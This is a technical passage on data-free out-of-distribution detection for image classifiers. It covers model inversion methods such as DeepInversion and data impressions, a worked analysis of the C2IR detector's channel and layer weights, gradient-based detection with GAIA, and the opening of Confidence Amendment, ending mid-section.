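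The example also shows why a batch should mix classes. In a batch containing only birds, the correct activations would have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, but the feature term would push them towards a mean of 5 and a variance of 17. *The Knowledge Within* (Haroush, Hubara and colleagues, 2019) describes this effect in a similar method, where the optimisation has to compensate for whichever classes are in the batch.

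### What each term adds on CIFAR-10

Yin and colleagues tested the terms through knowledge distillation, which trains a new "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a trained "teacher". The student started from random weights and learned only from synthetic images, so its accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images shows how much information about the classes the synthetic images contain. Each row below adds a term to the previous row.

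| Loss used to make the images | VGG-11 teaches VGG-11 | VGG-11 teaches ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 teaches ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 13.6% | 13.5% | 13.6% |
| + total variation and L2 norm | 36.6% | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| + BN matching (DeepInversion) | 84.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| + diversity term (Adaptive DeepInversion) | 90.8% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 92.3% | 92.3% | 95.4% |

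Random guessing would give 10%, so the student learns almost nothing from images made with cross-entropy alone, although the teacher classifies the published examples correctly. The two image priors help somewhat. BN matching adds between 44 and 61 points, far more than any other term. Because each term was added on top of the earlier ones, the experiment doesn't show how well BN matching would work without the priors.

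The second row corresponds to DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described in *Inceptionism* (2015). DeepDream became known for adding dreamlike objects to photographs, but it can also start from noise. It adjusts the image to raise the network's response to a chosen class while keeping neighbouring pixels similar, and places no constraint on the intermediate layers.

The fourth row adds a term that rewards disagreement between teacher and student:

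$$R_{\text{compete}}(x) = 1 - \mathrm{JS}\big(p_T(x), p_S(x)\big)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the output probabilities of the teacher and student, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ. Minimising this term produces images that the teacher classifies correctly but the student still gets wrong. As the student learns these images, the method makes new ones, so the set covers more of each class. The gain is about 6.5 points for the VGG-11 teacher and under two for the ResNet-34.

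An OOD detector has no student, so an operator who wanted this term would have to train one. The weights of the terms also depend on a student, because Yin and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the best student accuracy. If they measured that accuracy on real images, as they did for their results, an operator without data could not repeat the search and would have to reuse their weights.

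Distillation is also only an indirect test of synthetic images for OOD detection, because a detector needs each class's activations to have the right mean and often the right spread, while a student needs images that separate the classes.

### Do other networks recognise the images?

Inversion could produce images that exploit quirks of one network. To check this, Yin and colleagues inverted a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and gave the resulting images to four other ImageNet networks. The table shows the share of these images that each network assigned to the intended class.

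| Network | DeepInversion images | DeepDream images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| ResNet-50 (the inverted network) | 100% | 100% |

Other networks recognise most of the DeepInversion images, whereas the DeepDream images depend heavily on the network that produced them. However, all five networks were trained on the same dataset, so they may share some shortcuts. The DeepInversion images also seem easier to classify than real ones. The ResNet-18 recognises 94.4% of them, compared with 69.8% of real ImageNet images. Impressions may therefore show unusually clear examples of each class, which would make their activations less varied than those of real images.

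### Class impressions and data impressions

Before DeepInversion, other researchers had made synthetic images for specific classes without using BN statistics. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri and colleagues (2018) wanted to build a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes a network misclassify most images it is added to. Building one works best with training data, so they created substitutes called class impressions. According to the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), the procedure starts from noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 255 and changes it until the network predicts the target class with high confidence. Different starting noise produces different impressions.

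A class impression aims for a probability of 100% for one class and zero for all others. Real images seldom give such outputs, since a photograph of a cat usually gets a higher probability for "dog" than for "truck". Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2021), in *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models*, use this kind of similarity to choose more realistic targets. They estimate it from the final layer's weights, by taking the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors of each pair of classes:

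$$C(i,j) = \frac{w_i^{\top} w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

The method then rescales each class's row of similarities to run from 0 to 1. For example, if the cosines for "cat" are 1 with itself, 0.4 with "dog" and −0.2 with "truck", they become 1, 0.5 and 0.

These numbers become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that sum to one. The parameters must be positive, so in practice the zero must be replaced with a small positive value. The average list is proportional to the parameters, so for "cat" it is about 67% cat, 33% dog and almost 0% truck. The method draws a list from this distribution as a target, starts from a noisy image, and adjusts the image to minimise the cross-entropy between the target and the network's output. The resulting image is called a data impression. The loss has no image prior or feature term.

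A scaling factor $\beta$ multiplies all the parameters, which leaves the average target unchanged but controls how much individual targets vary. At $\beta = 0.01$, nearly every target puts almost all the probability on a single class, much like a class impression. Nayak and colleagues mostly use a mixture of 0.1 and 1.

When $\beta$ is small, a target drawn for one class can favor another. In the example, about a third of the targets drawn for "cat" at $\beta = 0.01$ would put nearly all their probability on "dog". For class statistics, an operator should therefore sort the impressions by their most probable class, not by the row that supplied the parameters.

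In distillation tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, data impressions gave more accurate students than class impressions did. They still fell short of real data on CIFAR-10:

| Teacher (accuracy) | Student | Taught with real images | Taught with data impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (83.0%) | AlexNet with half the channels | 80.1% | 69.6% |
| VGG-19 (88.0%) | VGG-11 | 84.9% | 74.1% |
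| ResNet-18 (86.5%) | ResNet-18 with half the channels | 86.3% | 81.1% |

These students did much better than the 30% to 40% that Yin and colleagues reported for DeepDream images, although neither method uses BN statistics. Realistic targets may supply some of the same information as BN matching. The two papers used different networks and training procedures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

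Nayak and colleagues criticise DeepInversion for working only on networks with BN layers and for summing several losses whose weights are hard to balance. Their method has a single loss and applies to any classifier with a final layer of class weights. However, it does not use the statistics stored in BN layers, which are the only direct record of the training activations in networks that have them.

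### Matching the statistics by their spread

Haroush and colleagues independently arrived at BN matching while looking for a way to quantise networks without data. Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, and usually requires sample images to find the range of each layer's activations. Where DeepInversion takes plain distances between means and between variances, this method treats each channel as a Gaussian distribution and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a stored mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and batch values $\mu$ and $\sigma$, it is

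$$\log\frac{\sigma}{s} - \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{s^2 + (m-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This formula accounts for a channel's normal spread. Suppose the batch mean is off by 1 and the variance is correct. The divergence is 0.5 if the variance is 1, but only 0.005 if the variance is 100. DeepInversion's distance for a single channel would be 1 in both cases, so channels with large activations can dominate its feature term. The KL version may work better for a detector that rescales deviations by their normal spread, as the Mahalanobis distance does, although neither paper tests this.

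Haroush and colleagues can generate images from the BN statistics alone, without choosing labels. These images might show any class or a mixture, so they are of little use for class statistics. A second version adds a label term, $e^{-\text{logit}/\text{scale}}$, which shrinks as the target's logit grows and so keeps the logit from rising without limit. It also makes several copies of each image, with random crops, flips and blanked-out patches, and combines their gradients to make the changes to the image steadier.

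The same divergence can measure how closely any set of images resembles the training data, which makes it a relative of Neural Mean Discrepancy.

### Optimising each image or training a generator

All the methods so far optimise the pixels directly, so they must repeat the whole optimisation for every new batch. The alternative is to train a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into images. The frozen classifier still supplies the loss, but the gradient changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels. After training, each new image takes only one forward pass through the generator.

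In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, the ResNet-18 student reached 92.2% accuracy with DAFL, a generator method, compared with 91.4% with DeepInversion and 93.3% with Adaptive DeepInversion. DAFL's images were unrecognisable to people. How realistic synthetic images look is therefore a poor guide to what a network can learn from them, and perhaps also to whether their activations are useful for OOD detection.

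In *Generator Born from Classifier* (2023), Yu and Wang train a generator using equations that relate the classifier's weights to its training examples. According to a theorem they build on, gradient descent under certain conditions leads to weights that satisfy these equations. For a linear classifier with two classes, the weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples nearest the boundary, with one class counted as negative. The loss trains the generator to produce images that satisfy the equations for the full network. The real training images satisfy them, but other sets of images might too. The published samples include recognisable digits and faces.

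A generator can suffer from mode collapse, producing only a few kinds of image whatever random numbers it receives. *InvCoSS* (Luo, Rui and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss to counter this when inverting medical imaging networks. The loss penalises a new image if its features point in a similar direction to those of earlier images. Mode collapse would make the estimated spread of a class too small and could shift its estimated mean.

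Direct optimisation avoids training a second network and can start each image from different noise, although this doesn't guarantee variety. It also produces a series of intermediate images between noise and impression, which a later OOD detector uses as training data. A generator is mainly useful when an operator needs very many images, and estimating means for a few classes may not require that many.

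### What replaces BN statistics in transformers

Vision transformers have no BN layers. They cut an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, represent each patch by a list of features, and use attention layers to combine information across patches. Their layer normalisation computes a new mean and variance for each patch and stores neither, so the feature term of DeepInversion has no stored statistics to match. Researchers have tried three kinds of solution.

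The simplest option is to leave the term out. *Sparse Model Inversion* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) keeps only cross-entropy and total variation. In the resulting images, the object usually fills a small area and the rest stays close to the initial noise, because the background contributes little to the loss. Optimising only the background patches lowered the cross-entropy from 10.78 to 10.69, while optimising only the foreground lowered it to 0.12. The method saves time by discarding background patches during optimisation.

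Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, question this choice. They kept about a quarter of the patches, selected by attention, at random, or by position. In a distillation test on CIFAR-10, all three ways of selecting gave an accuracy between 92.5% and 92.8%. With enough further steps, patches that first looked uninformative also developed recognisable parts of the object.

Such images are good enough for quantisation. Heo and Choi report 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet for a transformer with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, compared with 81.7% for the original. Quantisation is a less demanding test of the images than training a student network from random weights, because a quantised network already contains an approximate copy of the original weights.

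A second group of methods replaces the stored statistics with general properties of natural images. PSAQ-ViT (2022) computes the similarity between the features of every pair of patches. In a real photograph, patches of the same object resemble one another and differ from the background, so the similarities vary widely. PSAQ-ViT therefore raises the entropy of the similarities in the synthetic image, a measure of how spread out they are. *DFQ-ViT* (2025) combines this entropy with a label loss and total variation.

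Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Coupling of Decoupled Informative Regions*, compute the similarities from the patches' attention patterns instead. They approximate the similarities by a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, whose entropy is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

so raising the entropy simply means raising the variance. Their loss also encourages the attention heads, which are parallel parts of the same layer, to focus on similar regions.

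Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Entropy*, point out a weakness of this approach. Two sets of patches can have exactly the same spread of similarities even if one set's features lie in a plane and the other's span three dimensions. The researchers propose raising the rank of the similarity matrix, which counts the independent directions the patch features cover. In their measurements, real images have a higher rank than Gaussian noise.

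Computing the rank at every step would be slow, so their loss pushes the features of different patches apart. They prove that if no two of $N$ patches have a cosine similarity above $\epsilon$ in absolute value, then

$$\text{rank} \ge \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,\epsilon^2}$$

For an image with 196 patches, lowering the limit on the similarity from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the guaranteed minimum rank from 4 to 67. With 4-bit weights and activations, accuracy on ImageNet was over 10 points higher than with PSAQ-ViT.

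These properties hold for natural photographs in general, so a good photograph of an OOD object would satisfy them as well as one from the training set. BN statistics, by contrast, describe the activations of one particular training set. Qian and colleagues also state that they aim to preserve what the quantised network needs, not to approximate real data. Success at quantisation is therefore weak evidence that the images would give accurate class statistics.

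The third solution is to save statistics while the training data is still available. At the end of training, Luo and colleagues run the whole dataset through the network and store means and variances for its transformer blocks. They then match these statistics as DeepInversion matches BN values. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) stores the mean and standard deviation of every block's input. It also models the final features of each class as a Gaussian and uses samples from it as targets for inversion, because many different feature vectors can produce the same label.

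| Source | Replacement for BN matching | Needs statistics saved from real data? |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues; Heo and Choi | None | No |
| *DFQ-ViT* | Entropy of patch similarities | No |
| Qian and colleagues | Variance of attention similarities, agreement between heads | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Rank of patch similarities | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Means and variances for the transformer blocks | Yes |
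| Tong and colleagues | Means and standard deviations of each block's input, and a feature distribution for each class | Yes |

A small sample may be enough to estimate these statistics. Yin and colleagues replaced the BN values of a VGG-11 with statistics computed from random CIFAR-10 training images. The student reached 83.6% accuracy with statistics from 100 images and 61.8% with statistics from one image, compared with 84.4% with the original BN values.

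Tong and colleagues regard their method as data-free because the saved numbers are highly compressed and contain no identifiable information. But an operator who receives only the finished network can't compute those numbers. A developer who can still compute them could also save the class means and the covariance at each layer. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues needs exactly these statistics, so OOD detection wouldn't require inverting the network.

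## Comparing an input with the impressions of its predicted class

C2IR, the detector of Chen and colleagues, uses impressions to build a reference for each class at every layer of the frozen network. If the network labels an input "bird", the detector checks whether the input's activations resemble those of the bird impressions. The Gram-matrix detector of Sastry and Oore also checks for a mismatch between the predicted class and the input's activations, but takes its references from real training images.

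The method has an offline part, which runs once for each network, and an online part, which runs for every new input.

### Offline: one reference for each layer and class

Let layer $l$ have $n_l$ channels, each a grid of $P_l$ positions. Let $A_{l,j,p}(x)$ be the activation of channel $j$ at position $p$ when the network processes image $x$, and let $f_c(x)$ be the logit of class $c$, here called the class score.

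The first step uses inversion to produce a set $I_c$ of synthetic images, called impressions, for each class $c$. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues made 2,500 impressions per class, or 25,000 in total, which is half the size of the real training set.

**2. Average each channel over its positions.**

$$a_{l,j}(x) = \frac{1}{P_l}\sum_{p=1}^{P_l} A_{l,j,p}(x)$$

This turns every channel into a single number per image, as Neural Mean Discrepancy (NMD) does.

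**3. Compute the channel weights.** C2IR takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each activation, averages these gradients for each channel and passes the averages through a softmax:

$$g_{l,j}^{c} = \frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{\tilde{x}\in I_c}\frac{1}{P_l}\sum_{p=1}^{P_l}\frac{\partial f_c(\tilde{x})}{\partial A_{l,j,p}}, \qquad \omega_{l,j}^{c} = \frac{e^{g_{l,j}^{c}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n_l} e^{g_{l,i}^{c}}}$$

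Here $|I_c|$ is the number of impressions of class $c$, $g_{l,j}^{c}$ is the average gradient, and $\omega_{l,j}^{c}$ is the channel's weight. All weights are positive, and they sum to one within a layer. Dong and colleagues had suggested that NMD might also use gradients to measure the importance of channels, instead of training on shuffled images.

**4. Combine the channels into one number.** The weighted mean of layer $l$ for class $c$ and its reference value are

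$$\varphi_l^{c}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n_l}\omega_{l,j}^{c}\,a_{l,j}(x), \qquad M_l^{c} = \frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{\tilde{x}\in I_c}\varphi_l^{c}(\tilde{x})$$

**5. Compute the layer weights.** Some layers matter more than others for recognising a class. C2IR estimates this from the inversion itself, by comparing the noise $x_0$ at the start with the finished impression $\tilde{x}$. The sensitivity of a layer is a ratio, and a softmax over all $L$ layers turns the sensitivities into weights:

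$$s_l^{c} = \frac{r_l^{c}}{|f_c(\tilde{x}) - f_c(x_0)|}, \qquad \alpha_l^{c} = \frac{e^{s_l^{c}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e^{s_m^{c}}}$$

The numerator $r_l^{c}$ is a gradient-based measure of how strongly the class score responds to layer $l$ as the noise turns into an image. The denominator is the total change in the class score. Chen and colleagues call this use of gradients Measuring Gradient-based Importance.

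For each class and layer, the detector then keeps the channel weights, a reference value and a layer weight. With ten classes, that makes 660 numbers for a 64-channel layer. The Mahalanobis detector needs 2,720 for the same layer, most of them covariances.

### Online: prediction, deviation, sum

For a new input $x$:

1. Run the network once and take the class with the highest logit as the predicted class $\hat{c}$.
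2. At every layer, average each channel over its positions and combine the averages with the channel weights of class $\hat{c}$.
3. Take the absolute difference from the reference value of class $\hat{c}$.
4. Add up these deviations with the layer weights of class $\hat{c}$.

$$S(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l^{\hat{c}}\,\big|\varphi_l^{\hat{c}}(x) - M_l^{\hat{c}}\big|$$

All the gradients belong to the offline part, so an input needs only one forward pass.

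Using a separate reference for each class addresses the weakness of the stored BN means. In the earlier example of birds and trucks, an unfamiliar input with an activation of 5 matches the stored mean exactly. C2IR would compare that activation with about 1 if the network predicted "bird", or about 9 if it predicted "truck", and would find a deviation of about 4 either way.

C2IR uses only means, although an operator could also estimate variances from the impressions. A test by Dong and colleagues suggests that omitting variances barely affects detection. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, their trained detector reached an AUROC of 95.4% with channel means, 95.3% with channel variances and 95.6% with both.

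### A worked example

Take a network with two layers, and suppose its first layer has two channels. For the predicted class, the average gradients are 0.2 and −0.1. Since $e^{0.2} = 1.221$ and $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$, the channel weights are

$$\frac{1.221}{2.126} = 0.574, \qquad \frac{0.905}{2.126} = 0.426$$

The impressions have channel means of 1.0 and 0.5, and the input has 1.4 and 0.1. The first channel has risen by 0.4 and the second has fallen by 0.4, so the deviation of the layer is

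$$|0.574 \times 0.4 - 0.426 \times 0.4| = 0.059$$

Let the second layer deviate by 0.30, and let the two layers have sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.5. The softmax gives layer weights of 0.401 and 0.599, and the anomaly score is

$$0.401 \times 0.059 + 0.599 \times 0.30 = 0.20$$

Almost all of this comes from the second layer. If both channels of the first layer had risen by 0.4, its deviation would have been 0.4 and the score 0.34.

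### Offsetting changes can cancel

The first layer contributes so little because C2IR adds up the channels before it takes the absolute value, so opposite changes can cancel completely. For example, an input with channel means of 1.213 and 0.213 differs from the impressions by +0.213 and −0.287, but its weighted mean equals theirs.

The simplest version of NMD uses the opposite order, taking the absolute difference for each channel before averaging, so a rise in one channel can't cancel a fall in another. In the worked example, it would give the first layer a deviation of 0.4.

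Adding first also has an advantage, because it averages out the ordinary variation between ID images. Suppose a layer has 512 channels with equal weights, and each channel average varies independently around its class mean with a standard deviation of 0.4. The typical deviations are then:

| Input | Add, then take the absolute value (C2IR) | Take absolute values, then average |
|---|---|---|
| ID image | 0.014 | 0.319 |
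| All channels shifted up by 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.322 |
| Half shifted up by 0.4, half down by 0.4 | 0.014 | 0.467 |

C2IR's order detects a small shift that all channels share, which the other order almost misses, but it misses a large shift that raises some channels and lowers others, which the other order detects easily. Real channels are correlated, so the two orders would differ less in a real network.

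*DAVIS* found lower activations for OOD images in most dimensions of the last feature vector, which suggests that shared shifts are common in that layer. There is less evidence for earlier layers.

The softmax adds to the problem by discarding the sign of the gradient. In the example, a rise in the second channel lowers the class score, but the channel still gets a positive weight. With the signed gradients as weights, scaled so that their absolute values sum to one, the same input would have a deviation of

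$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4 + (-0.1)\times(-0.4)}{0.3} = 0.4$$

because both changes raise the class score. Signed weights have a blind spot of their own. If both channels rose by 0.4, they would give only 0.13.

### One function in place of the largest difference

Chen and colleagues present the deviation as an integral probability metric (IPM), which takes the largest difference in averages over a family of functions. C2IR instead uses a single function at each layer, the weighted mean $\varphi_l^{\hat{c}}$, which it fixes before it receives the input, so it doesn't search for the largest difference.

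*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review of such metrics, explains that the family of functions must be rich enough for the metric to be zero only when the two distributions are equal. A single weighted mean is not nearly rich enough. In a layer with $n_l$ channels, the channel averages can change in $n_l$ independent directions, and $n_l - 1$ of them leave the weighted mean unchanged. A high deviation is therefore evidence that the input differs from the impressions, but a low one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

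If a family of weighted means includes every set of channel weights, positive or negative, whose absolute values sum to one, the largest difference is the biggest change in any single channel. In the example, that is 0.4, compared with 0.059 for C2IR.

Taking the maximum might not give a better detector, however. With 512 channels, an ordinary ID image will usually have at least one channel that is far from its mean by chance, so ID scores would rise too. According to the same review, a larger family also makes the metric harder to estimate. Here the estimate must come from a single image.

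NMD also skips the search, but it keeps one function per channel. C2IR keeps only one per layer and has no data for training a detector, so its results depend much more on the choice of weights.

### The channel weights are nearly equal

The gradients come from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a method for explaining a network's predictions. It produces a heatmap of the image regions that support a class, such as the part of a photograph that shows a dog. Like C2IR, Grad-CAM averages the gradients of the class score over the positions of each channel. It then multiplies each channel's grid by that average, adds up the grids and replaces negative totals with zero.

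Grad-CAM uses the signed average gradients directly. Only their relative sizes affect the heatmap's pattern, so doubling them all leaves it unchanged. A softmax instead depends on their absolute differences. If all average gradients in a layer lie between $-g$ and $g$, no channel can have more than $e^{2g}$ times the weight of another. A tenfold difference in weight requires average gradients that differ by about 2.3.

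Gradients in real networks are often much smaller than that. Many networks, including ResNets, average the last layer's channels over all positions and multiply the results by the class weights. The gradient for a channel is then its class weight divided by the number of positions. A ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 typically ends with 512 channels on a 4-by-4 grid. If the class weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, the gradients run from −0.031 to 0.031, and the channel that raises the class score most gets a channel weight only 6% larger than the channel that lowers it most.

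Earlier layers probably have even more equal weights. *GAIA* (2023), a later paper by the first author of C2IR, plots the average gradient of each channel at four depths of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, and these averages grow in magnitude with depth. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their heatmaps are much worse at distinguishing classes at earlier layers. They designed their method mainly for the last convolutional layer, whereas C2IR applies the gradients throughout the network.

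With nearly equal weights, the weighted mean is close to the plain average of all channels. Suppose one channel averages 1 on birds and 9 on trucks, and another averages 9 on birds and 1 on trucks. Each channel separates the classes, but their plain average is 5 for both. Pooling the channels can therefore hide differences between classes that the class references were meant to preserve, much as pooling the classes does in the BN statistics.

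An operator could make the weights more selective by multiplying the gradients by a constant before the softmax. But without real examples, the operator would have little basis for choosing the constant.

### Layer weights: a small denominator and unequal scales

The sensitivity formula divides by the change in the class score between the starting noise and the impression. This change is usually large, because inversion is meant to raise the score. It can be small if the network already assigns the noise to the target class, which can realistically happen because classifiers can be very confident about random noise.

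For one impression, the change is the same for every layer, so it doesn't alter their order. It decides how strongly the softmax favours the layer with the largest response. Take two layers with responses $r$ of 1 and 2:

| Change in class score | Sensitivities | Layer weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.475 and 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 4 | 0.119 and 0.881 |
| 0.1 | 10 and 20 | 0.00005 and 0.99995 |

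Both layers count about equally when the score change is large, but the detector effectively uses a single layer when the change is very small. A few impressions with tiny score changes can also dominate an average of sensitivities over many impressions. Adding a small constant to the denominator, or discarding such impressions, would prevent this.

The choice of layer weights matters. Lee and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set. Without their optional adjustment of the input, the TNR at 95% TPR rose from 54.5% with the last layer alone to 91.5% with a weighted sum over layers. Their fitted weights can shrink to nearly zero for an unhelpful layer, whereas C2IR's weights can do so only if the sensitivities differ by several units.

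C2IR's weights also don't depend on the kind of OOD input, although the tests of NMD showed that different layers work best for detecting SVHN and CIFAR-100. A layer that matters for recognising a class, such as trucks, isn't necessarily the best one for detecting an OOD input, such as a house number from SVHN.

Another difficulty is that layers differ in scale. Suppose an ID image typically deviates by 2 at one layer and by 0.02 at another. An OOD input that raises the smaller deviation tenfold, to 0.2, changes the sum less than ordinary variation at the first layer does. C2IR's formula doesn't correct for this, but the Gram-matrix detector does, and Sastry and Oore tested that detector without the correction.

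Besides its main detector, the paper tests a version closer to C2IR, which measures the squared distance from the class mean, divided by the variance. The table shows the TNR at 95% TPR for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network and OOD set | Deviation from | Entries of the Gram matrix | Layers rescaled | Layers not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SVHN | Class mean | All | 80.2% | 38.2% |
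| ResNet, SVHN | Class mean | Diagonal only | 70.7% | 19.9% |
| ResNet, SVHN | Smallest and largest values | All | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | Class mean | All | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Class mean | All | 27.4% | 29.2% |

Each diagonal entry describes a single channel, so these entries are the nearest equivalent of C2IR's channel averages. They also show the largest loss without rescaling, at 51 points. However, the detector did slightly better without rescaling on the DenseNet, and on the ResNet with CIFAR-100. Layer scale can therefore matter a great deal, but its effect depends on the network and the OOD set.

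C2IR's layer weights might compensate for differences in scale, but only by chance, since they measure how the class score responds, not how large a deviation normally is. Dividing each layer's deviation by its average over the impressions could correct for scale without training data, but only if the impressions vary about as much as real images do.

The same applies to channels within a layer. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, C2IR doesn't divide a channel's deviation by its normal spread. Lee and colleagues found that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance detected Tiny ImageNet images as OOD better than the plain distance to the class means did.

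### What happens when the predicted class is wrong

Every step of the online part uses the predicted class. An OOD input has no correct class, so the detector relies on the mismatch between the input and whichever class the network predicts. If the network misclassifies an ID input, the input is compared with the wrong reference. In the example with birds and trucks, a bird with an activation of 1.2 deviates by 0.2 from the bird reference, but by 7.8 from the truck reference, which is used if the network classifies it as a truck.

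An operator may want an alarm on a misclassified image, but standard benchmarks count it as an error. The ResNet-34 that Yin and colleagues inverted is 95.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, so it misclassifies 4.6% of the test images. If a detector gave all of these high scores, they would make up nearly all of the 5% of ID inputs that it may reject at 95% TPR. The threshold would then have to rise, and the detector would miss more OOD inputs.

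The detector of Lee and colleagues avoids this dependence by using the closest class mean at each layer, regardless of the network's prediction. The closest mean for an image can be that of birds at one layer and trucks at another. C2IR could do the same, because it already stores a reference for every class. It would then compare the misclassified bird with the bird reference again, and the deviation would fall to 0.2.

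Comparing each input with its nearest reference would also reduce the deviations of OOD inputs. Suppose there is also a cat class with a reference of 4, and the network labels an OOD input with an activation of 5 as a truck. The input's deviation from the truck reference is 4, but its deviation from the nearest reference is only 1. With more classes, the references lie closer together, and an OOD input is more likely to fall near one of them. Using the predicted class therefore makes the test stricter for OOD inputs, but it also causes false alarms on misclassified ID inputs.

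Neither choice helps much with an OOD image that resembles its predicted class. A bus from CIFAR-100 may produce activations close to those of a truck, so a comparison with truck impressions may show nothing unusual.

### Do the impressions and the layer weights help?

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their design on the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. They first checked how close two substitutes came to the real class means, which they could compute because they had the training data for this experiment. The means from the impressions were closer than the stored BN averages.

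This test is easy to pass because the BN averages pool all classes. If a channel has a real bird mean of 1 and a stored mean of 5, any estimate between −3 and 5 is closer to the real mean than the stored value is. An estimate of 4 would count as an improvement, even though it is off by 3. The result shows that the impressions recover some class-specific information, but not that they recover it accurately.

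In the second comparison, which tested detection, the impression means beat the BN averages under every layer weighting. The gradient-based layer weights also improved detection, so each part of the method helps on its own.

These results are stronger evidence for the method than the distances between means, because they measure how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs. The problems raised above (cancellation between channels, nearly equal channel weights and unequal layer scales) could all weaken the detector, but class-specific references still have an advantage in this network. The channel weights are the hardest part of the method to justify. If they are as close to equal as the calculation for the last layer suggests, replacing each of them with $1/n_l$ would hardly change the score.

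### Gradients of the input itself

C2IR computes gradients on the impressions and uses them as fixed weights. *GAIA* instead computes gradients for the new input and uses them to judge whether that input is OOD, so it needs no impressions. It is based on the observation that OOD images produce more extreme average gradients in some channels, and far fewer individual gradients of exactly zero, than ID images do.

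One version of the method measures the share of positions in each channel where the gradient of the predicted class's score isn't zero. It squares these shares, adds them up over all channels and layers, and takes the square root:

$$S(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{n_l} q_{l,j}(x)^2}$$

where $q_{l,j}(x)$ is the share for channel $j$ of layer $l$. Squaring gives large values more influence, so that the many small values from early layers don't drown them out. There is nothing to tune and no reference to estimate, but every input needs a backward pass as well as a forward one.

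On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, this version reached an average AUROC of 99.3% over SVHN, Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and two collections of places and textures, compared with 92.2% for the energy score. Most of the information came from the later layers. Used alone, the first of the network's four blocks gave an AUROC of 67.1%, and the last gave 98.8%.

The results were less consistent elsewhere. With a different network trained on CIFAR-100, the same version scored 73.4% on Tiny ImageNet, below the energy score's 77.9%. On ImageNet, the version based on average gradients did better, with 91.9% against 86.9%. An operator without examples would have to choose between the two versions without knowing which works better. Both also perform worse on vision transformers, and the paper says gradient-based explanations are less suited to these models.

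## Training a separate detector on the path from noise to image

Confidence Amendment (CA) keeps images from every stage of inversion and trains a second network on them. Early images, which are still close to noise, serve as OOD examples, and late ones serve as ID examples. C2IR, by contrast, reduces its impressions to a few numbers per class and layer and makes almost no use of the intermediate images. Zhao, Cao and Zhang (2023) introduced CA in *Out-of-Distribution Knowledge Distillation via Confidence Amendment*. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty*.

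The frozen network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an image is in-distribution or OOD. When Zhao and colleagues inverted a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that an image could get a high-confidence prediction after only a few steps, when it was still plainly OOD. A second network trained to copy these predictions would copy the overconfidence too, so CA corrects, or "amends", them before training it.

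### The noisy update

Each chain of images starts from Gaussian noise $x_0$ and a random target label $y$, and runs for $T$ steps:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \rho\,\nabla \log p_y(x_{t-1}) - \rho\,\nabla R(x_{t-1}) + \eta z$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the frozen network gives to the target label, $\rho$ is the step size, $R$ is a regulariser that keeps the image realistic, and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise of strength $\eta$. The first gradient lowers the cross-entropy. Without training data, $R$ consists of DeepInversion's three other terms, so each step differs from a DeepInversion step mainly in the added noise.

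The strength of that noise is ambiguous. The paper defines each step as a Gaussian with variance $\eta$, which would make the last term $\sqrt{\eta}\,z$, but writes it as $\eta z$. At $\eta = 0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.1 under the first reading and 0.01 under the second.

The number of chains equals the number of training images. For CIFAR-10 and $T = 1000$, this gives 50,000 chains of 1,001 images, or about 50 million images. Neighbouring images in a chain are nearly identical, so Zhao and colleagues train on only six per chain, at steps 0, 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, for a total of 300,000.

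### The amended labels

The training target for the image at step $t$ mixes the frozen network's prediction $p(x_t)$ with the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every class the same probability:

$$Q(x_t) = (1-\alpha(t))\,U + \alpha(t)\,p(x_t), \qquad \alpha(t) = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^a$$

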